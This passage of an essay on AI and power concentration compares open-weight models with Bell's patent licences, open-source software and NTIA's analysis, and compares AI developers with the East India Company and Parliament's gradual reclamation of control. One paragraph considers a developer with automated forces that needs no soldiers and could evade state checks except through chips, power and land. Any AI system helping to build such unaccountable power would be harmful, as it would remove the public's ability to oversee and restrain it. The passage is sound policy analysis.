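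Sharing would probably help less with AI than it did with Bell's patents. A patent explains how an invention works, so companies mainly needed permission to use it. A company that receives a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Models also become outdated much faster than Bell's inventions did. The free licences covered only Bell's existing patents, and it could charge reasonable royalties for later ones, but many of the existing patents stayed useful for years. A model released once under government order could be well behind the frontier within a year.

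### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy, change and reuse. It is the closest technical parallel to open-weight models, and its results have been mixed. Programmers have given away operating systems, databases and thousands of smaller tools since the 1980s, and nearly every technology company now depends on them. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a US government agency's analysis of open-weight models, notes that open sharing of code has added trillions of dollars to the world economy, but also that the few companies that now dominate the technology industry grew up in the same period.

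Free code helped some of those companies overtake older ones. Google and Facebook began as small firms running on open-source software, so they did not have to pay licence fees to established companies such as Microsoft. Once they were large, their advantage came from things nobody gave away, including enormous data centres, records of what users did, and the users themselves.

Google's Android phone system shows how a company can give away code and keep control. Anyone may use Android's basic code, but it doesn't include Google's app store or maps. In 2014 Amazon launched a phone that used the free code without Google's store. Amazon had plenty of money and skilled engineers, but its phone had far fewer apps than other Android phones. The lack of apps and the high price both put buyers off, and Amazon stopped selling the phone after about a year.

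Publishing code can strengthen the company that publishes it. NTIA describes how a business might open an AI model so that others adopt its technology, improve it without pay and leave competitors' versions unused. Google and Facebook published TensorFlow and PyTorch, the tools that most researchers use to build AI. One analyst NTIA cites suggests this may have entrenched both companies further. The publisher may also start charging later. NTIA gives the example of Meta, which planned to charge the largest cloud companies for offering its Llama 2 model.

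NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, because compute and skilled staff would stay scarce. It saw more benefit for companies that build products with the models. A hospital could adapt a model without sending patients' records to a supplier, and a start-up could compete with a company that might otherwise cut off its access. In 2026, use of open models grew while most revenue still went to closed ones, which is consistent with this expectation.

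User feedback is another scarce resource. The owner of a popular chatbot sees which answers people reject and can use this to improve the next version. A developer that publishes weights usually does not see how other people use them. Users may also adapt the model in different ways, so their improvements are scattered across many versions.

Openness is less effective at spreading power in AI than in ordinary software. A volunteer with a cheap laptop can fix a fault in an open-source program, and everyone can then use the fix. Improving a large model usually requires expensive training, and volunteers cannot easily combine their separate improvements into one better model. But if an open model could write software as well as a skilled engineer, a small company that could afford the compute would no longer need to compete with the largest ones for engineers.

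### The East India Company

Unlike the largest technology companies, which dominate markets, the East India Company had an army and ruled a large part of India. It began by hiring guards for its trading posts and enlarged its forces in the 1740s to fight its French rival. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. Eight years later, as Mukunda notes, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought in more taxes. An AI developer grows in a similar way when its revenue pays for chips that bring in more revenue, although it has to persuade customers to pay.

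Parliament took back control from the East India Company in steps over 85 years, helped by the company's own weaknesses. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament agreed, but in 1773 it passed a law that let ministers see the company's letters about taxes and military affairs. A law of 1784 created a government board that could overrule the company on political and military matters. The company also needed Parliament to renew the charter that gave it its privileges. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833, leaving it to govern India on the state's behalf.

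The East India Company still had its army, and most of the soldiers were Indian. The uprising of 1857 began when some of them turned on their British officers. Britain suppressed it with great violence and took over the company's territory and forces in 1858. Thousands of the company's European troops then objected to being transferred to the crown without being asked, and the government had to let them leave.

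Unlike the East India Company, a developer with automated forces would have no soldiers who could rebel, and if it earned enough it would not need a loan from the state. It would still need chips, electricity and land, which a government could withhold if it acted in time. The Company's directors and shareholders also lived in London, within reach of Parliament and far from their army, whereas a developer's leaders might live in the same country as their machines.

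In 1858, Britain took over the East India Company's army and tax revenue in India. This ended the company's power but did not spread it to Indians, whom Britain governed for another 89 years.
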